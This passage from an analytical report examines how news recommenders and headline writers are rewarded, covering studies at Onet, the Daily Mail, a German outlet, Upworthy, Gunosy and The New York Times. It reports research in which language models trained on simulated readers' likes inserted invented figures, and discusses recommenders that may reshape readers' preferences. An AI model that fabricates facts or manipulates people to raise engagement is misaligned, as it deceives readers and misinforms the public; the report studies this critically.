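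A more serious objection is that simulated readers behave however their designers decided. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning program would act on its incentive to change people, and they note that real settings may not be like that. They cite studies in which changing what real people saw altered their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences, so a recommender could plausibly change readers too. But they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

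In DRN's live test, readers' clicks were more uniform when the program planned ahead. It may have been narrowing their tastes, or only getting better at finding the tastes they already had. A news site could tell these apart by giving one group of readers a version that plans ahead and another group a version that doesn't. After several months, it could show both groups the same randomly chosen stories (Yahoo has shown random stories to part of its traffic). If neither version had changed readers' tastes, the two groups should click on much the same mix. The site could also survey readers to check whether they welcomed any difference.

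### Training a writer on likes

A program that writes text can raise engagement without changing the reader. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning for office and posting about the news. In the news setting, a model received a CNN or *Daily Mail* article and had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

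For each of 1,024 training articles, the model wrote two posts. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 readers with different biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated reader commented on the posts and chose one to like. El and Zou then trained the writing model to imitate the posts most readers liked, and in a second version also to predict the readers' comments. This method is simpler than a full reinforcement learning algorithm, but it also makes the model more likely to write what the audience rewarded.

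El and Zou tested the trained models on another 1,024 articles. They used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check each post for figures not in the article, which they counted as disinformation. They repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the share of contests each trained model won against its untrained version, and the share of posts with added figures.

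| Readers described by | Model | Trained on | Contests won | Added figures before | Added figures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Qwen | Winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Biography | Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Biography | Llama | Winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Biography | Llama | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
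| Demographics | Qwen | Winning posts | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Demographics | Llama | Winning posts | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama | Winning posts and comments | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

In their abstract, El and Zou report the second row's results as a 7.5% boost in engagement that came with 188.6% more disinformation. This means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests instead of half, and that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. Training raised approval in all eight cases but raised the share of posts with added figures in only three. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect on disinformation depends on the audience. They found more consistent increases in misleading sales pitches and in populist language in campaign statements.

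The mixed result makes sense because the simulated readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not tell a real figure from an invented one. A reward like this does not constrain accuracy, and whether accuracy rises or falls may depend on the model and on what its audience likes.

The measure of disinformation is also narrow. It would miss an invented quotation or a false claim about what caused an event, and it would flag a correct figure taken from another source. Human annotators checked 20 posts and disagreed with GPT-4o on two of them. That is a small test for a measure whose largest change was three posts in a hundred. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. Still, some of the errors matter. One article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least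 78 people, and a trained model's post put the number at 80.

El and Zou tested the models on real people only in the sales setting, where participants preferred the trained model's product description in 56% of 925 judgements. Real readers of news posts might behave differently, and El and Zou suggest that people who know something about the subject may punish invented claims.

Real click data from a video notification service raises a similar concern. *PushGen* (2025) reports that people are much more likely to click notifications that name a pop idol or contain a specific number. The service's developers explored reinforcement learning and concluded that it could amplify this preference until the program invented details that weren't in the video. They now train the writing model on examples and use a separate model to choose among its drafts by comparing them in pairs. This limits how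 far clicks can shape the writing, but an invented number may still make a draft more attractive. A newsroom that did the same would have to check every draft against the story before ranking them.

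## Onet.pl: a business measure as the reward

At Onet.pl, one of Poland's largest news sites, the reward is a figure that the company keeps private, whereas Yahoo's and MSN's programs learned from clicks and DRN's developers published their reward formula. Radziszewski and Ociepka (2024) describe the site's recommendation system, Aureus, in *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* and call its reward a "business KPI" (key performance indicator). They work for the site's owner, Ringier Axel Springer Polska, and report large gains in the KPI from live tests.

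### From hand placement to Aureus

The company first built Aureus to curate Onet's news feed automatically. The program picked the stories that were doing best with readers as a whole and ignored individual tastes. Seale, in *Ringier Axel Springer increases user engagement with focus on automation*, reports a webinar in which Piotr Turek, the company's head of data products, described the change. Before automation, a dedicated staff member arranged each block of stories on the homepage by hand. Afterward, editors chose the content and checked its quality, and the program decided where to put it, though editors could override its decisions. By Turek's account, Onet kept both of Yahoo's safeguards.

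Turek also claimed an "extreme improvement in content diversity", with three times as much content reaching readers. That increase could come from showing different stories to different readers, without any one reader seeing a wider range.

### Thompson sampling with two stories

Aureus's developers tried several bandits and got the best results from two. One adds an uncertainty bonus, as LinUCB does. The other, Thompson sampling, keeps a curve for each story that shows how plausible each possible click rate is. To choose a story, the program draws one click rate at random from each curve and shows the story with the highest draw. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) starts every headline with a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), on which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. Each click adds 1 to the first number, and each non-click adds 1 to the second.

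Suppose a football story has had 4 clicks from 40 showings, so its curve is Beta(5, 37), with an average of 0.119. The table gives the chance that a newer hospital report gets the higher draw, depending on how many clicks and showings the report has had.

| Hospital report's record | Curve | Average | Chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 showings, no clicks | Beta(1, 10) | 0.091 | 32% |
| 10 showings, 1 click | Beta(2, 10) | 0.167 | 63% |
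| 39 showings, no clicks | Beta(1, 40) | 0.024 | 3% |

The program shows the hospital report with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the better story. W. R. Thompson wrote about this probability in a 1933 paper that *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites. With so few showings, a single click nearly doubles the report's chance, even if the click was accidental. As the number of showings grows, the curves narrow and a single click matters much less.

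A Beta curve suits a reward that is either 0 or 1. Onet's KPI can take many values, so Aureus needs a different kind of curve. The program can still choose by drawing a value from each curve and comparing them.

### Adding readers' tastes

To account for differences in taste, the developers divided readers into groups and ran a separate bandit for each. *Trend-responsive User Segmentation Enabling Traceable Publishing Insights* (Misztal-Radecka, Rusiecki and colleagues, 2019) describes the original method. A program sorted the words in the company's articles into 50 topics, averaged the topics of everything each reader had opened in the past 14 days, and divided readers into ten groups with similar averages. The company later replaced the topics with a method that works in any language because it doesn't analyse the text.

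*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) shows how the bandit changes when readers are grouped by age and gender. The system recommends readers' comments and keeps a separate curve for each comment in each group. Its reward is the click. Its developers also track later reading but don't include it in the reward. Onet could reward later reading with the same setup, since only the number used to update the curves would change.

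Misztal-Radecka and colleagues tested grouping for 30 days on six sections of Onet's homepage, using a simpler bandit that sometimes picks at random. Grouping raised the bandit's lead over random choice from 28.9% to 44.1% in the general section, but only from 21.2% to 23.1% in the news section. The researchers suggest that big events draw readers whatever their usual interests. If so, personal taste would be least useful for placing the stories that matter most to editors.

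The system also uses the reward to advise editors on what to commission. If a group's average KPI falls more than one standard deviation below the average for all groups, the system labels it "unsatisfied" and lists the group's topics and the articles it liked before. This could alert an editor to readers the site is neglecting. But the list can include only subjects that readers have already responded to, so a council that nobody has covered would never appear on it.

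The newer parts of Aureus make predictions for individual readers. A language model turns each article into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists for everything a reader opened in the past 30 days. A neural network uses that average to predict which articles the reader will click. Radziszewski and Ociepka also trained versions that weighted each click by its KPI, and this raised the KPI in live tests.

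Aureus rescales the bandit's scores and the prediction model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average. Suppose that, for a keen theatregoer, a storm warning scores 1.0 from the bandit and 0.3 from the prediction model, while a theatre review scores 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, the warning ranks higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. With 40% of the weight on the bandit and 60% on the model, the review ranks higher, at 0.68 to 0.58. Setting the weights is therefore an editorial decision, even if the only aim is to raise the KPI.

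### The tests on article pages

Radziszewski and Ociepka randomly assigned readers to different versions of the recommendations below each article. They compared the average KPI of the recommended articles with that of the plain Thompson sampling bandit.

| Method | Change in KPI |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −35.2% |
| Plain bandit | 0 |
| Bandit by reader group | +21.6% |
| Articles similar to the one on the page | +26.6% |
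| Bandit by group, mixed with similar articles | +37.7% |
| Bandit by group, mixed with predictions for each reader | +35.2% |
| All three mixed | +43.9% |

Recommending similar articles, which involves no reinforcement learning, beat both bandits. The full mixture did about 14% better still, so the bandit and the predictions seem to add something. Radziszewski and Ociepka caution that they tested a "curated sample of users" in one part of the page, and that other conditions might give different results. They report no sample sizes or margins of error, which matters most for small gaps, such as the one between 37.7% and 35.2%.

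The position on the page may matter too. A reader who has just finished an article about a football transfer may well want another, while a reader opening the homepage may want to know what has happened today. If recommending similar articles works well below a story, that is therefore only weak evidence about how to arrange the homepage.

### What a gain in an undisclosed measure shows

Because readers were assigned at random, the differences in the table probably reflect the methods rather than the readers. An outsider can reasonably conclude that Aureus got better at raising whatever the KPI measures in that part of the page. The results don't show whether the whole site gained, since readers who click a recommendation may skip something else, as they apparently did in the Google News experiment.

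It is also unclear what changed for readers. Suppose the KPI were total reading time, and the plain bandit got 100 clicks of 60 seconds each. A gain of 43.9% could mean 144 clicks of 60 seconds, 100 clicks of 86 seconds, or 200 clicks of 43 seconds. An editor would probably welcome the 86-second visits and worry about the 43-second visits, but the KPI would be the same in both cases.

The company has given some clues about its KPIs. In the 2019 homepage test, the KPI combined page views and time spent with a penalty for bounces, though Misztal-Radecka and colleagues withheld the details as "business secrets". *How we personalized onet.pl with multi-armed bandits*, a talk by two of Onet's data scientists, Bujak and Rusiecki, describes the task in its abstract as choosing articles "in a way that maximizes your profit". In *Inside Ringier Axel Springer Poland’s transformation strategy, guided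 by quality and responsiveness*, Henriksson (2025) reports that the chief executive, Aleksander Kutela, said Onet had moved from page views to total time spent. These clues don't establish what the KPI was below articles in 2024, because Turek said each block of the page could have its own.

If the KPI included revenue, it might mostly reflect a small share of readers. Digiday's *Media Briefing* of October 2026 reports that at five publishers, 1% of users brought in 60% to 81% of subscription and advertising revenue.

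Radziszewski and Ociepka's tests on old records offer better evidence than these clues. The top five articles chosen by the neural network had an average KPI of 3.25, about ten times the 0.31 for random articles. Among the articles that readers clicked, the averages were 62.1 and 60.3, a difference of only 3%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from choosing articles that more people clicked, rather than articles that were worth more once clicked. The live results may break down differently, but a KPI can evidently include more than clicks and still rise mainly because of them.

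There is a fair case for keeping the formula private. Henriksson reports that Onet carries content from more than 300 partners who share the revenue, and they would have a reason to write articles to suit a published formula, as the *Daily Star* does for MSN. But the company could report clicks, reading time and revenue separately for each version without revealing how it weighs them.

### Do the results show what readers need?

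Radziszewski and Ociepka write that live testing lets them evaluate a model's "alignment with the actual needs of users". As with DRN, the live results differed from those on old records. The neural network beat the similarity method on the records, but mixing the bandit with similar articles did slightly better live. They attribute this to the difficulty such networks have with fast-moving news. However, the similarity method compared articles with the reader's history in the offline test and with the article on the page in the live test, so this change could also explain the reversal.

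A live test shows alignment with readers' needs only if the KPI measures those needs. The 2019 formula penalizes bounces, which are usually visits that end after one page, so it can count against a story that tells a reader all she needs, as Mike's thunderstorm alert did. To support the claim about needs, the researchers would have to measure separately how well readers' needs were met and check that this improved along with the KPI.

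Kutela views the company's choice of measure more favourably. He said Onet was once somewhat associated with clickbait, but became one of the most trusted media outlets in Poland after it switched to time spent. This is consistent with time spent being a better measure than page views. But Onet also hired leading journalists and invested in video and personalisation, so nobody can tell how much the measure contributed. Kutela was also describing his own company's success.

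### Blended measures without reinforcement learning

Other publishers have changed what they measure without training a program on the new measures. Digiday's *From page views to propensity* describes how the *Daily Mail* spent 2025 and early 2026 moving away from page views. Lewis Buttress, chief product and innovation officer of its owner, DMG Media, said "every dashboard in the newsroom was page views" when he arrived in January 2025. The newspaper has since added time spent on each page, repeat use over seven days, and a "golden metric" that combines traffic and dwell time with sharing, commenting and saving. Buttress said the aim was to distinguish valuable journalism from low-quality volume.

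The reasons were also commercial. The *Mail*'s monthly visitors fell from about 348 million in March 2023 to 218 million in March 2026, and it wants to grow from 350,000 subscribers to a million by 2028. A former director of audience at its sister paper *Metro*, who introduced a similar golden metric there, told Digital Content Next that measures must be strongly linked to business goals.

The *Mail*'s weights aren't public, but an invented example shows how a blended reward can work. Each click earns 1 point, each minute of reading earns 1, and each share, comment or save earns 5. The figures are for 1,000 impressions of each story.

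| Story | Clicks | Minutes read | Shares, comments and saves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity teaser with little behind the headline | 120 | 24 | 2 | 154 |
| Unfounded rumour about a mayor | 80 | 80 | 30 | 310 |
| Storm warning | 60 | 30 | 4 | 110 |
| Budget explainer | 40 | 100 | 6 | 170 |

Ranking by clicks alone puts the teaser first and the budget explainer last. The blend ranks the explainer above the teaser because people read the explainer but abandon the teaser. This reduces the advantage that a click reward gives to a tempting headline. Accidental clicks also count for less, since they bring little reading time.

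The blend still puts the rumour first, because readers who believe it stay, share it and argue in the comments. The storm warning falls to last place because it is short. The score doesn't measure whether a story is true, how it affects people who never read it, or whether the page already has three stories like it. The ranking also depends on the weights. Without the points for shares, comments and saves, the teaser would overtake the explainer again, by 144 to 140.

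A newsroom that uses such a score as a guide can ignore it when it ranks a rumour above a storm warning, but a program that uses it as a reward can't. Staff may also feel unable to ignore the score if their pay depends on it. Waugh (2026) reports in *Confusion and anger as publisher moves journalists to pay-per-click contracts* that *The Gamer* now pays writers $8 per thousand clicks.

The American news site Axios took the opposite approach and told its journalists to stop chasing clicks. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Output down, page views up* that Axios published 22% fewer stories in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and got 30% more page views. The war in Iran helped, although Axios's head of news said the trend was positive even without those stories. The figures show that a site can publish less without losing traffic, but there was no comparison group to establish whether editorial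 judgement caused the increase.

### Does personalisation pay?

In 2019, 73% of 200 digital leaders surveyed by the Reuters Institute saw personalisation as critical to their future, according to Digiday's *The pivot to paid is bringing renewed focus on automated personalized content*. Digiday's September 2026 *Media Briefing* reports that publishing executives at a private meeting in Miami disagreed about whether it was worth the effort.

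Most of their evidence concerned newsletters. One executive reported a 20% rise in click-through from early tests of an automated briefing. Another had automated a newsletter after its editor left, and found that open and click rates didn't change. This second executive called the result "kind of a win" because it saved staff time, but also worried that the newsletter no longer felt distinctive. Those rates couldn't show whether the worry was justified, since readers might keep clicking on a newsletter they would no longer miss.

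Professional readers of a third publisher wanted the same briefing as their peers so they wouldn't miss anything. A reward that adds up each reader's own clicks doesn't measure this benefit, which depends on what other people see.

Some stronger evidence that personalisation can bring in money comes from the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, which reported a rise of up to 11% in subscriptions from personalising its front page, according to IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization*. Most of the executives in Miami, though, expected any payoff to come from tailoring prices and free access to individual readers, rather than from choosing their headlines. The *Mail* has been testing such a paywall on half its global audience, using software that selects which stories to charge for based on the reader's habits and the story's topic.

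## Field experiments on clicks, headlines and article quality

The executives in Miami based their arguments mostly on small newsletter tests. A large German news outlet had already run a much bigger test on its homepage, comparing the clicks that a personalisation program and its editors each attracted. Experiments at Upworthy, an American website, and Gunosy, a Japanese news app, add evidence on which kinds of headlines and articles attract clicks.

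None of these experiments tests a full reinforcement learning system. The German program predicted clicks from past behaviour, Upworthy's editors compared headlines they had written, and Gunosy moved staff-approved articles to the top of the list. The results still matter for choosing a reward, because a program rewarded for clicks would learn to favour whatever got the most clicks in these tests.

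### One slot on a German homepage

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe the German experiment in a working paper called *The Editor and the Algorithm*. The unnamed outlet had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its revenue from advertising. Its editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. From December 2017 to the spring of 2018, the outlet randomly assigned each visit to either the editors' page or a version on which a program chose the fourth article. Returning readers often saw both versions. The program chose from the same 80 articles and typically picked one that the editors had placed ten slots lower.

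The program used the method that Liu, Dolan and Pedersen had developed for Google News. It scores each category of news, picks the category with the highest score, and shows an article from it. If overall interest in each category is steady, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{N \times \text{reader's share} + G \times \text{general share}}{N + G}$$

Here $N$ is the number of articles the reader has clicked, and the two shares are the proportions of her clicks and of everyone's clicks that went to the category. The constant $G$ sets how many clicks she must make before her own record counts as much as everyone else's. In an invented example, $G$ is 10, and readers in general give 30% of their clicks to politics and 15% to football. One reader gives 20% to politics and 60% to football.

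| Her clicks so far | Politics score | Football score | Category shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Politics |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Football |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.53 | Football |

The method involves no exploration, so it isn't a bandit, but it optimizes for clicks on the slot, as Yahoo's and MSN's bandits did.

### When the editors got more clicks

Across all visits, the program's choice got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors'. When Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same reader, the program's choice got about 4% more. The second comparison leaves out people who visited only once, about whom the program had no data. The 4% is therefore a fair estimate for returning readers, but an outlet that let the program fill the slot on every visit should expect the small loss.

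The program did better with more personal data. For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editors' choice got more clicks, although the program matched the editors for newcomers with mainstream tastes, even without any history. At about five visits, the program's choices began to get more clicks than the editors', and at 50 they got 18.5% more. Further data added little. The program also needed recent data. When a coding error in January 2018 cut off new personal data for six days, its choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editors'.

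The editors also did better when the news was surprising. On the fifth of days when readers' interest in a subject was unusually high, the program's small lead became a small deficit. It did badly with sports stories on days when Germans won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. During surprises in the talks to form a German government, its lead on political stories shrank but didn't disappear. One likely reason is that the program updated its scores only once a day, while an editor can change the page as soon as news breaks. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that more experienced editors got better results.

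These wins were all measured in clicks. The outlet's editors watched its traffic figures closely and tended to choose homepage articles from categories that drew many page views. They were partly pursuing the same goal as the program, so the comparison is a fairer contest but a less useful test of editorial values. Nobody rated the importance or accuracy of the articles that either side chose.

### What a mixture could add

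In the published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate that the best combination of editors and program could raise clicks by up to 13%, but no group of readers saw a page arranged that way.

Using editors for some readers and the program for others could get more clicks than using either for everyone. Suppose newcomers provide 40% of a slot's clicks and regular readers 60%, and that the program gets 15% fewer clicks than the editors from newcomers but 18% more from regulars. If the program replaces the editors for everyone, clicks rise by 4.8%. If it replaces them only for regulars, clicks rise by 10.8%. A site could apply this rule without anyone judging a story's quality, because the rule depends only on how much data the site has about the reader.

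In the 2021 paper, Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the whole page would bring in only about $18,000 a month in extra advertising, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist. They assumed that the gain of nearly 4% would apply to every click on the site, but that figure excludes one-time visitors, whom a fully automated page would also have to serve.

Some results changed between versions. *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*, Aeppel's account of the June 2019 version, reports that the program matched the editors' performance at around ten visits. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020), in a version called *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, report that the program outperformed the editors after more than five visits and that clicks rose by about 1% overall. The abstracts of the 2020 and 2021 versions also include a warning that personalisation narrowed what people read,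 which is absent from the abstract of the 2024 article.

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) publicly registered the trial more than a year after it had finished and listed clicks as the only outcome. The registration is therefore not evidence that they planned the comparisons by type of reader or type of news day before seeing the data. The trial covered over 150 million visits, so the main patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, but deciding which days count as surprising leaves more room for judgement.

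### Did readers' interests narrow?

Claussen and colleagues measured the range of topics by squaring each broad topic's share of a reader's clicks and adding up the squares. A reader who clicks only on sport scores 1, and one who divides her clicks evenly among four topics scores 0.25. The score for clicks on the fourth slot averaged about 0.75, and it was 6% higher when the program chose the article. For someone who reads only two topics, that is like the favourite's share of clicks rising from 85% to 88%.

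The program picked from each reader's favourite category, so some narrowing was inevitable. The slot received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the effect on anyone's overall reading was probably small. Holzleitner and colleagues found that light personalisation at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten made reading more varied, so personalisation does not always cause narrowing.

The narrowing was greater for readers who had visited more often. Claussen and colleagues interpret this as the program reinforcing readers' preferences and leading them into a "rabbit hole". As in DRN's live test, the program may instead have been getting better at finding tastes that readers already had. It is hard to tell which happened, because each reader alternated between the two versions of the page. If the program had permanently changed a reader's tastes, she would have kept them on the editors' page,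 and comparing the two versions would not have shown the change.

### Negative words at Upworthy

Upworthy, founded in 2012, became famous for headlines that people found hard to resist. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors and compared the click-through rates. A headline bandit automates this testing and, unlike Upworthy's editors, shifts traffic to the leading headline as clicks come in.

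In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

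Those percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of only 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. Other features of the headlines made more difference. In one test of four headlines for a story about cannabis, the best had a click-through rate of 0.94% and the worst 0.58%. Across all the tests, a headline's length predicted clicks better than its negativity did.

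An editor would never spot an effect this small in a single test. Distinguishing a click rate of 1.42% from one of 1.39% at two standard errors takes about 1.1 million impressions of each headline, and Upworthy's headlines averaged about 3,800. A program that learned from thousands of tests at once could find the effect, as the researchers did. If its reward were clicks, it would start to favor negative wording on every story, and the editors might find nothing wrong with any single headline.

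We have good reason to trust the finding, within its limits. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before they received the main part of the data. According to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*, two teams had independently submitted papers with almost identical results from the same archive, then merged the papers.

Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole later reported, in *Correction to The Upworthy Research Archive*, that 7,004 of the archive's tests (22%), run between June 2013 and January 2014, may not have assigned headlines at random. The probable cause was software that stored copies of pages and served the same headline to many visitors. Teams that had used the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports that none of their findings changed materially.

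The dictionary misclassifies some words. The worst cannabis headline described a question as "kind of important", and the dictionary counted "kind" as a positive word. The second most common positive word in the sample was "pretty", which often means only "fairly". Such mistakes probably obscure the effect rather than create it. A larger limitation is that editors wrote each headline as a whole, so a headline with a harsher word may also have been more specific or more intriguing. Randomly assigning visitors to headlines therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself.

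Negative wording is also not a sign of poor work, since an accurate headline about a fatal fire has to be negative. The results show that a system rewarded for clicks will tend to pick the more negative of two headlines, whether or not that headline is fair. They don't show whether readers prefer worse journalism, because all the headlines in a test led to the same story.

The tests also can't measure what happened after the click. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* that each test recorded how many visitors selected each version. Nobody recorded whether those visitors finished the story or felt cheated by it. One clue is that click-through rates declined over Upworthy's life, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to its style losing its novelty. Because each test compares headlines shown at the same time, testing can keep finding winners even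 as readers tire of all the headlines.

Adding shares to the reward, as the *Daily Mail*'s golden metric does, might not help. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negative articles get more shares and warns that this gives journalists a reason to produce more of them.

### Better articles at the top of a Japanese app

Gunosy recorded what readers did after clicking on an article, and its staff judged the quality of the articles. In *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021) classed an article as high-quality if it met three criteria and low-quality otherwise. It had to be credible and free of exaggeration. It had to be objective, accurate and of suitable length, without vulgar or violent content. Its headline had to match the text.

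Software labelled an article low-quality if it contained any word from a list of vulgar, violent or cruel terms. A high-quality label needed the approval of all three experts from the company's content team. Over 30 days, 4,472 articles were labelled low-quality and 537 high-quality. A careful report of a murder trial could easily have contained a word from the list, so the two groups probably differed in subject as well as quality.

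In records from Gunosy's news app, low-quality articles had a higher click-through rate than high-quality ones, but readers scrolled less far through them. A reward for finished articles might therefore rank the high-quality group higher. Suppose 6% of readers click a low-quality article and 40% of those finish it, while 5% click a high-quality one and 60% of those finish it. Per hundred impressions, the low-quality article would be finished 2.4 times and the high-quality one 3 times. If only 45% of those who clicked the high-quality article finished it, that number would drop to 2.25, and the low-quality article would still rank higher. Gunosy rescaled its figures to protect its business, so outsiders can't calculate which group this reward would favor.

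Iizuka and colleagues followed this with a month-long A/B test. One group of readers got the app's usual ranking, while the other got high-quality articles in the top three positions, directly above an advertisement. The company didn't allow a version that deliberately promoted low-quality articles. The table gives the change in the group shown high-quality articles.

| Measure | Apple devices | Android devices |
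|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate on articles | −3.19% | −4.13% |
| Advertising sales per reader | +3.61% | +5.59% |

Readers also clicked on more advertisements, and more of those clicks led to a purchase, an installation or a request for information. (Holzleitner and colleagues' review credits the test with a higher click-through rate, but that was the rate for advertisements.)

Iizuka and colleagues suggest that low-quality articles draw attention away from advertisements, or that good articles make people trust the service. It may also be that readers found less to open in the top three positions, so more of them reached the advertisement in the fourth, whatever the articles' quality. That would explain the extra clicks on advertisements, but it less easily explains the higher proportion of clicks that led to a purchase or sign-up. To separate these explanations, Gunosy would have needed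 a third group who saw articles that attracted equally few clicks but were not especially good.

Some of the drop in article clicks may reflect weaker personalisation, because the inserted articles displaced ones that the app had chosen to suit each reader. However, high-quality articles also got fewer clicks in the records.

### Do clicks favour poor work, or does quality pay?

Gunosy's experiment is the only one of the three that supports both claims, because it measured both clicks and advertising sales for the same readers. A bandit choosing between the app's two rankings would reject the one with better articles if its reward were article clicks, but keep it if its reward were advertising sales. If the reward were a weighted average of the percentage changes in clicks and sales, the bandit would choose the ranking with better articles on both kinds of device as long as sales had at least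 47% of the weight.

The claim that poor work gets more clicks has wider support, but only in a weak form. Gunosy's low-quality articles drew more clicks, and negative words gave Upworthy's headlines a small advantage unrelated to the reporting. The German results count against any stronger version. In that experiment, experienced editors choosing one page for everybody got more clicks than a program designed to maximise clicks whenever the program lacked data or the news moved fast. If the worst story available always got the most clicks, the editors must have chosen worse stories than the program did, and nothing in the experiment suggests that.

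The claim that better articles increase advertising revenue rests mostly on one month of data from one company, and on one type of advertisement. When Iizuka and colleagues divided the advertisements by type, the increase was statistically significant only for finance. Advertisements for dating apps and cars showed no increase. The effect was also stronger among readers who gave more than a fifth of their clicks to social and economic news. A site that sells dating advertisements to people who come for entertainment might lose clicks by promoting better articles and earn nothing extra.

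## The New York Times: a bandit inside editors' rules

Gunosy's test put approved articles in three fixed positions and lost some clicks as a result. Editors at The New York Times have more controls over the program that ranks stories on parts of their home page. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the company, described them in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). At the time, algorithms were helping to fill nearly half the page. The program is usually a contextual bandit, and most of the controls limit what it can show without changing what it learns from.

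The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on the home page. It has used recommendation algorithms since 2011, but for years only in minor positions. In a 2019 talk, *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, Coenen said that until 2018 a box called "Recommended for You" could show anything from about the past seven days. Editors then began choosing a separate pool of stories for each part of the page. A few years later, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*, an algorithm ran a box called "In Case You Missed It" below the Opinion section. By spring 2024 the Times had permanently assigned an algorithm to the features module at the top right, one of the most widely read parts of the page.

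Personalisation is not supposed to affect the main news. The New York Times' *Personalization* (2023), a help page for readers, describes the paper's mission as "a shared news judgment for the most important news of the day". During big events, though, editors can use an algorithm to add related coverage near the top.

### Pooling, ranking and finishing

The home page consists of modules, blocks of stories that each have their own purpose. An algorithmic module starts with a pool of eligible stories. Editors either pick these stories by hand, as Yahoo's did, or agree on rules that software uses to collect them. With the second method, a story may enter the pool without anyone judging whether it suits the module. This is less risky than in MSN's later feed because the stories are the Times's own journalism.

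The bandit then ranks the pool. In the version Coenen described, the reward was a click. The bandit kept a set of coefficients for each article and retrained every 15 minutes. To choose articles, it drew a click rate for each one from the range consistent with the data so far, as Onet's Thompson sampling does. One version adjusted its estimates for 13 regions, seven in the United States and six elsewhere. Another adjusted them for the share of a reader's past reading that came from each desk. The regional version got slightly more clicks than one that ignored context and recommended a slightly wider range of articles.

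In the last step, called finishing, software applies the newsroom's rules to the ranked list. It can move a story to the top because an editor has pinned it, or move one down because the reader has already opened it.

The arrangement seems to have changed little since. UXDX's *Data Science at The New York Times*, a summary of a 2025 talk by the Times's chief data scientist, Chris Wiggins, describes modules that each have an eligible set of stories, an agreed "success score" and business rules. In 2024 Yang's team also wanted to test reordering whole modules by importance, engagement and readers' tastes. That would be a larger step, since an algorithm could then decide whether a reader saw opinion or recipes first. The summary doesn't mention reordering modules.

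### Two scores for editorial importance

The Times has two ways of giving the ranking a number for importance. Editors can rank the stories in a pool, usually with newer and more newsworthy ones higher. Or software can infer a story's importance from how long it has stayed in prominent positions on the home page. The first method takes up editors' time, whereas the second uses decisions they have already made. (Aftenposten has a news value score for a similar purpose.)

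Both methods lose information. A rank records only the order, so the best story of a quiet Sunday gets the same top rank as the fall of a government. Time on the page depends on what else is happening. The Sunday story may lead for eight hours because nothing replaces it, while a major story that broke 20 minutes ago has had little time on the page. If the software also counted positions that the bandit had chosen, the score would partly measure past clicks. According to UXDX, Wiggins's team learns importance from how editors promote stories, then discusses the resulting rankings with people instead of treating the score as the truth.

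Yang doesn't give the formula that combines importance with the bandit's estimate. A simple one would rescale both and take a weighted average, as Aureus does with its scores. The table shows this for three invented stories, with the lowest click rate rescaled to 0 and the highest to 1.

| Story | Estimated click rate | Editors' rank | Score with 30% weight on importance | With 50% | With 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
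| Housing investigation | 2% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Column on phones in schools | 4% | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Profile of an actor | 5% | 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each story ranks first at one of the three weights, so whoever sets the weight has as much influence over which story leads as whoever ranks the stories. The bandit still learns only from clicks, but ranking by the combined score has much the same effect as adding a bonus to its reward each time it shows an important story, so this is the only control that comes close to changing the reward.

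### Pins, boosts and filters

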